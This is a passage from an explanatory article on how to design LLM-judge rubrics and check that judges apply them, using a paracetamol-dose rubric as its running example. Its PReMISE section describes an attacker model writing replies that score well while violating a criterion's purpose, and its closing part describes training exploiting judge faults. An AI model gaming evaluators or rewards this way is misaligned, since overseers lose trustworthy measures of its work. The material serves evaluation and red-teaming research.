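| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |

Splitting the rubric raised the error in 17 of 20 cases. The three exceptions were the smaller judges on the biology answers, where the rubric was already a list of up to 22 items. Metaprompting and prompt optimization also did badly on several tasks. With metaprompting, every judge's error on the harmful requests was above 0.43.

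Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, and they say in their summary that it cuts error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That range comes from comparing it with weaker judge models, GPT-4.1 nano and the older Prometheus, not with the other four methods, so the table is better evidence for their recommendation.

Still, criteria decomposition is quite different from the rewrite of the medicine rubric. A model generated the subcriteria, and the weights came from artificial examples. The HarmBench rubric also has conditions that override everything else, such as giving no credit for harmless output. A weighted sum can't enforce such conditions, so the decomposed rubric isn't equivalent to the original. That may be why the error more than doubled for GPT-4.1.

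The experts also gave each essay a single overall score, so a judge that forms an overall impression might match them for the same reason. The itemized rubric for the biology answers is the most similar to the medicine rewrite, and the differences there were mostly within the margin of error. None of the five judges was a reasoning model, and all are now old. Still, the results are a good reason not to expect better scores just from splitting a rubric into items.

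### Which text to split

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) found that the effect of splitting depends on which text the judge splits. The judge had to decide whether a reference fully or only partly supported an answer. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, half of the answers copied the reference and the other half covered only the first half of its points. The table shows accuracy for three ways of judging.

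| Judge | Split the answer into claims | No splitting | Split the reference into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

A judge that splits the answer into claims and checks each one can pass an incomplete answer, because its list doesn't include what the answer left out. Splitting the reference instead gives the judge a list of points to look for in the answer, and uses about 28% more tokens than no splitting.

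*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites Zhang's work as evidence that fine-grained splitting hides omissions, but this is true only of splitting the answer. Splitting the reference may help less in practice than it did in the test, because the test's incomplete answers lacked exactly the points that this method checks. When Zhang relabelled 60 items by a looser standard, splitting the answer did slightly better than not splitting.

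The questions in the medicine rubric are better because they start from what a reply should contain. A judge that checked only the claims a reply makes could pass a reply that never mentions the liver.

### What smaller questions cost

The first drawback is extra computation. Rulers used an average of 4,812 tokens per school essay, compared with 1,421 for a direct score. Separate prompts also cost more, although *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the price rises much less than the number of calls.

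A more serious problem is that checkable questions can miss what the rubric's author cared about. "Uses a medical term without explaining it" is easier to check than "plain language", but a reply made of long, tangled sentences would pass. Narrow, easily scored criteria can also dominate a total, even when readers agree on that total. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) found that model-written Korean essays beat students' essays by 18.35 points, and that two formal criteria accounted for 44.7% of the gap. Readers agreed well on the total (intraclass correlation 0.821) but poorly on creativity (0.405) and natural phrasing (0.231).

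Splitting a rubric also doesn't stop judges from matching cues when they grade each criterion. A judge that treats fluent writing as a sign of quality can answer "yes" to the dose question, just as it might have given a high overall score. The errors that judges shared in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* were also on single criteria.

Exact arithmetic can even increase the effect of such an error on the score. If a fluent reply has the wrong dose, a liver warning and no unexplained terms, the correct total is 3, but one wrong "yes" on the dose raises the score to 10. The question that controls a cap therefore needs the most careful checking. Here, software could compare the number in the quoted sentence with 4 grams and send any mismatch to a person. A rewritten rubric also needs the same tests for cue-matching as the original.

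### Code, model or person

The best way to handle a criterion depends on how many forms a correct answer can take and whether there is a standard to compare the answer with.

| Who decides | Suitable criteria | In the medicine rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Totals, caps, word limits, required formats, exact numbers or names | The total, the cap and the quotation check |
| A model with a reference answer | Facts and required points that a text can express in many ways | The dose and the liver warning |
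| A person | Creativity, natural phrasing, unclear terms, exceptions | What counts as plain language, and disputed doses |

Code fails when correct answers vary in ways its author didn't foresee. A search for "4 grams" would reject "eight 500 mg tablets", which is the same amount. A model can match the two, and the supplied dose gives it a definite amount to check against.

Giving the criteria in the last row to a person doesn't guarantee a reliable score, because people may disagree on them too, as the Korean readers did. But a person can decide what a criterion means and add that decision to the rubric for later cases. Rulers has a category for items that no short quotation can prove, and for these it can lower the verdict's confidence or flag the text for human review.

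## Testing whether a judge follows its rubric

A developer who has chosen a judge and written a rubric still has to find out whether the judge applies it. An evaluator can check this in five steps:

1. Score a few anchor replies whose correct scores are obvious.
2. Compare the judge with simple baselines that can't apply the rubric.
3. Build matched sets, in which the replies stay the same and the rubric changes.
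4. Damage one trait of a good reply at a time.
5. Collect extra divergence cases and report the results on them separately.

The examples below use the rewritten medicine rubric. It gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a liver warning and 2 for having no unexplained medical terms, and it caps the total at 3 unless the dose is right.

### Anchors

Lin used blank sheets and official answers as anchors. The blank sheets scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers earned at least 90% of full marks in 285 of 288. In each of the three exceptions, a judge gave an official answer zero once and full marks on its other two attempts, which is a reason to grade anchors more than once.

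Anchors catch major faults, such as a broken prompt or a judge reading the scale backwards, but they miss many others. When Lin removed both the official answer and the criteria from the prompt, agreement among the judges fell sharply, but the official answers still averaged 95.7% of full marks.

A harder test is to pair a question with material meant for a different one. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) asked a judge whether retrieved evidence addressed a scientific question, then swapped in evidence retrieved for a different question. The judge found a connection in 67 of 90 genuine pairs and 18 of 90 mismatched ones, so a 20% rate from this judge is roughly what mismatched evidence would produce. For the dose question, the equivalent test is a fluent reply about another medicine, which should fail.

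Anchors can also expose faults in the rubric. The rewritten medicine rubric gives an empty reply 2 points because it contains no unexplained medical terms. A judge that awards those points is following the rubric correctly, so the rubric's author should change the rule to allow language points only for replies that state a maximum dose.

### Baselines

The evaluator then checks how well simple predictors do. One uses only the wording of the criterion, another uses only surface features such as length and spelling, and a third always gives the most common verdict. On some public datasets, predictors like these match human labels about as often as LLM judges do.

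If a baseline does as well as the judge, high agreement on that test set is no evidence that the judge follows the rubric. A judge that beats the baselines may still be using subtler cues instead of the rubric. For comparison, the evaluator should also check how well the wording-only predictor matches human verdicts.

### A complete matched set

Uyar's matched sets combined a base rubric with two paraphrases and a reversal. The set below adds a changed dose and changed weights. It uses two replies:

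- **Fluent reply:** "The most you should take is 3 grams in any 24 hours. Taking more than that can damage your liver."
- **Clumsy reply:** "Max for analgesic use is 4 gram in 24 hour, all together."

The fluent reply gives the wrong dose under the original rubric but earns the other 5 points. The clumsy reply gives the right dose but omits the warning and leaves a term unexplained. Each cell shows the correct answer to the dose question, then the correct total. A "yes" earns the dose points in every version of the rubric, and the cap applies after a "no".

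| Version | Dose question | Fluent reply | Clumsy reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Does the reply give the maximum as 4 grams in 24 hours, and no other maximum? | no, 3 | yes, 5 |
| Paraphrased | Is 4,000 mg in 24 hours the only maximum that the reply states? | no, 3 | yes, 5 |
| Reversed | Does the reply fail to give the maximum as 4 grams in 24 hours, or give another maximum? | yes, 10 | no, 0 |
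| New dose | Does the reply give the maximum as 3 grams in 24 hours, and no other maximum? | yes, 10 | no, 0 |
| Reweighted | As in the original, but the dose is worth 2 points and plain language 5 | no, 3 | yes, 2 |

A judge that relies on fluency always answers "yes" for the fluent reply and "no" for the clumsy one, which is correct in the reversed and new-dose versions. A judge that relies on its own knowledge that the maximum is 4 grams, rather than on the rubric, gets the other three dose questions right. Only a judge that uses the rubric can get all five right, so a judge should pass a set only if all its verdicts are correct.

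A judge that handles the new dose but not the reversal probably has trouble with negative wording. If it handles the reversal but not the new dose, its own knowledge may be overriding the rubric. Repeating the test with an invented medicine would help show whether this is the cause, because the judge has no knowledge of that medicine's dose.

The reweighted version is only for judges that see the points. If software computes the total, an ordinary software test is enough.

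The evaluator should also run the original version several times to measure the judge's own noise. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of paraphrased instructions, points out that disagreement between reworded versions includes this noise.

### Checking that a reversal really flips the verdict

It is easy to reverse a criterion incorrectly. The dose question has two parts joined by "and", so its opposite needs "or". Someone might instead write "Does the reply give a maximum other than 4 grams?" Listing every kind of reply reveals the mistake.

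| Maximum stated in the reply | Original | Faulty reversal | True reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grams only | yes | no | no |
| 3 grams only | no | yes | yes |
| Both | no | yes | yes |
| None | no | no | yes |

The faulty version works for the first three kinds of reply but fails for a reply that states no maximum, because "no" is then correct both times. Some of the reversals in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* may have had this fault, although the researchers checked them by hand.

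Points can cause a similar mistake. When a criterion carries negative points, the right verdict on a good response is "false". A judge prompt printed in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has to state this explicitly. If an author reverses a question and also switches which answer earns the points, the verdict should flip but the total should stay the same.

People should then confirm the expected verdicts without knowing which version is the original. Chen and colleagues required agreement of at least 0.75 among human annotators, and used separate model families to write, check and judge the edits.

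Leaving the check to a language model is risky. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna check sentence pairs in which one sentence was supposed to be grammatical and the other not. On English pairs, the models chose the same sentence as the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label most people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%.

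The models' false alarms also tended to fall on harder pairs. Among pairs that people accepted, ten open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that the study's main LLM filter flagged than on the rest. Deleting the flagged pairs therefore made the tested models look better. The study tested grammar, but a model that screens matched sets could also discard the ones that other models fail. To avoid a similar bias, the evaluator should remove faulty sets before seeing any of the judge's verdicts.

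### How many sets are enough

Suppose a judge fails a share p of all matched sets. The probability that it passes n independent sets in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a judge has no failures in 60 independent sets, its true failure rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. When there are no failures in n sets, this limit is approximately 3/n. With one failure in 60 the limit is 7.7%, and with two it is 10.1%.

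| To put the failure rate below | Sets needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A judge with a true failure rate of 2% would pass all 60 sets only 30% of the time, so one or two failures are a reason to run more sets before rejecting the judge.

The sets must also be independent. Sixty sets about 60 different medicines are close to independent, but five versions for each of 12 medicines count as only 12 independent sets. Even with independent sets, the limit applies only to the kind of criterion and text that the evaluator sampled.

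Some cases in a test may not be relevant to its conclusion. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which stress-tests model-written rubrics as training rewards, found that swapping the judge did not change the exploit verdicts in 60 test cases. Only 10 of the 60 contained an exploit, according to the study's reference evaluator. If none of those 10 verdicts changed, swapping the judge could still change as many as 26% of verdicts on actual exploits.

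### Damaging one trait at a time

Matched sets change the rubric. The next test keeps it fixed and makes one change to a reply that deserves all 10 points.

| Change to the reply | Points that should be lost | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 grams becomes 3 grams | dose, and the cap applies | 3 |
| The liver warning disappears | warning | 7 |
| "Can damage the liver" becomes "is hepatotoxic" | plain language | 8 |
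| Several words have spelling mistakes | none | 10 |
| Irrelevant sentences follow the answer | none | 10 |

If spelling mistakes change the judge's verdict on the dose, its overall impression of the answer is probably affecting that verdict. If the verdict is still "yes" when the dose is wrong, the judge missed the only thing the question asks about.

*AutoMetrics* (2025), a method for generating evaluation measures, summarizes such tests with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of damaged texts that score lower than the originals, and stability is 1 minus the average score change after edits that preserve quality. The sensitivity measure is too lenient for a rubric with a cap. A judge that lowers the total from 10 to 9 for a wrong dose counts as fully sensitive, although the correct total is 3.

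Testing a criterion also requires more than one kind of error, because a judge may catch some kinds more often than others. Chen and colleagues found that all seven judges were more likely to notice when a scientific claim was broadened to cover more situations than when it was made to sound more certain. The gap averaged 0.121 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test the dose criterion, an evaluator could change the number in one reply, change "24 hours" to "12 hours" in another, and write in a third that nobody needs to stay below the maximum.

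When damaging an answer doesn't lower its score, the rubric may be responsible. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu deliberately damaged answers to questions from HealthBench and from WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply, but irrelevant additions often had to affect more than 35% of sentences before the score fell by a quarter. The researchers' plain-language summary calls this a blind spot in the graders. But a judge that follows its rubric should ignore filler if no criterion penalizes it, as in the medicine rubric.

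### Reporting divergence cases separately

An ordinary sample may contain only a few fluent replies with wrong doses. To get more, the evaluator can write equal numbers of replies for each combination of right or wrong dose and fluent or clumsy wording. Half of these replies are divergence cases, either fluent with a wrong dose or clumsy with a right one.

Accuracy on this enriched sample is not an estimate of accuracy in normal use. If d is the share of divergence cases in normal use, then

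overall accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy on ordinary cases + d × accuracy on divergence cases

A judge that is right on 97% of ordinary cases and 55% of divergence cases has an overall accuracy of 92.8% when divergence cases make up 10% of the data, and 80.2% when they make up 40%. Reporting both accuracies lets readers calculate the overall accuracy for their own data.

Asgari and colleagues separately report the share of correct outputs that the judge passes and the share of flawed outputs that it catches. A judge that passes everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. They compare two versions of a rubric with an exact McNemar test, which counts only the verdicts that changed. If ten verdicts change and nine of them become correct, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

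Divergence cases can only test cues that the evaluator thought of, so a reply could still get a high score in a way the evaluator didn't foresee.

### PReMISE and replies written to exploit a rubric

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a May study from Amazon, treats a rubric as a measurement specification, because the same judge measures something different when given a different rubric. Its audit checks whether the criteria are well formed and help predict human preferences, whether judges agree when using them, and how easily a bad reply can exploit them. The study searches for such replies automatically.

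For the last check, an attacker model, Kimi K2 Thinking, is given a criterion and writes a reply meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scores the reply from 0 to 10. Mistral Large 3, which is given neither the score nor the attack strategy, checks whether the reply is a real exploit. An attack succeeds if the reply scores at least 7 and Mistral Large 3 confirms the exploit. The researchers made 500 attempts per criterion on rubrics from six methods, including their own.

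| Source of the rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 46.4% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% |
| PReMISE, after repair | 0.519 | 36.0% |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% |

Judges agreed about equally well under Inverse CAI and AgentEval, but exploits succeeded far more often under Inverse CAI. The repair used examples of past failures to edit the criteria, for instance by adding a cap or naming something the judge must not reward. It cut successful exploits by about 10 percentage points. A developer who checked only agreement with people would have missed this improvement, because accuracy in predicting human preferences barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%.

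The exploit rates are approximate. When three people checked exploits the verifier had flagged, a majority confirmed 72.7% of them. If that share is the same before and after the repair, the confirmed rates would be about 34% before and 26% after, not counting exploits the verifier missed. A stronger attacker might also find more exploits.

A successful exploit can mean that the judge misapplied a sound criterion or that it correctly applied a loose one. *Rubricon* (2026) tests for loose criteria by having a model write the weakest plausible answer that still satisfies the whole rubric. For the medicine rubric, that could be "4 grams in 24 hours at most. More can damage the liver." This answer earns 10 points without mentioning how far apart to take the doses. If a clinician finds it inadequate, the judge was still right to give full marks, and the rubric needs another criterion.

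### Repeating the tests when the judge changes

A judge's test results don't carry over to its successor. In July, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Of the six upgrades, only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B clearly improved accuracy, and only on two datasets. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest MiniMax release tested, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

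Polling the same judge several times was not a substitute for using a better one. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on one dataset rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because it mostly repeated its errors. Yang and colleagues also found larger gains when two judges debated, but their software had recorded first answers it couldn't parse as votes for A without logging them, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. An evaluator should keep the raw outputs and count those the software can't parse.

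Two versions of a judge can have similar accuracy but give very different scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. Of the proposals in its top 30%, 59% were not in version 3.1's top 30%. Only 14 percentage points of that turnover came from the upgrade; the rest also appears when the same version is run twice. The Gemma upgrade added 35 points of turnover.

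Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls on a fixed set of texts before putting a new judge into use. If most scores have collapsed onto one value, the developer should not deploy the judge. If the ranking of the texts has changed by more than the usual noise, the developer should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If the whole scale has only shifted, recalibration may be enough. In a trial on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test correctly detected that scoring had become stricter, but the small set understated the effect. The two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the test texts, compared with 33% of the full collection.

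This check detects a change in the scores, not whether either judge follows the rubric, so the matched sets need another run as well.

### How much failure is tolerable

A judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two systems if they affect one system more than the other. Errors that affect both equally usually just shrink the gap between them. Suppose a judge passes every correct reply. System A gives the right dose in 80% of its replies and writes fluently, so the judge also passes half of its wrong doses. System B is right 85% of the time but writes clumsily, and the judge catches all its mistakes. The judge then passes 90% of A's replies and 85% of B's. Its error rate averages 5% across the two systems, yet it ranks the worse one first. The evaluator should therefore measure the judge's error rate on each system separately. If both rates are below 5%, errors can change the gap by at most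 10 points, so a larger reported gap means the ranking is correct.

When a judge grades individuals, errors don't average out for the person who receives the wrong grade. When Lin replaced the two most expensive judges on the exam questions with the two cheapest, scores changed by 0.019 of full marks on average, but one answer's score changed by 0.167. At a 5% failure rate, 500 of 10,000 students would get a wrong result. A reasonable minimum is that the judge fails no more often than trained raters do on the same scripts, that people review grades near a pass mark, and that students can appeal. Comparing the judge with the raters also requires analysing both in the same way, because measures such as Sunkavalli's halo estimate depend strongly on the method of analysis.

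When a judge's scores are used as training rewards, even a low failure rate can be too high, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Suppose 2% of a model's replies exploit a fault in the judge and get full marks. If the model writes 16 replies to each question, about 28% of the questions will have at least one such reply, and training will make similar replies more common. The limit from 60 matched sets then no longer holds, because it described the replies the model wrote before training. As training proceeds, the evaluator has to draw new test cases from the model's current replies, run new attacks on the rubric, and have people read a sample of the highest-scoring replies.
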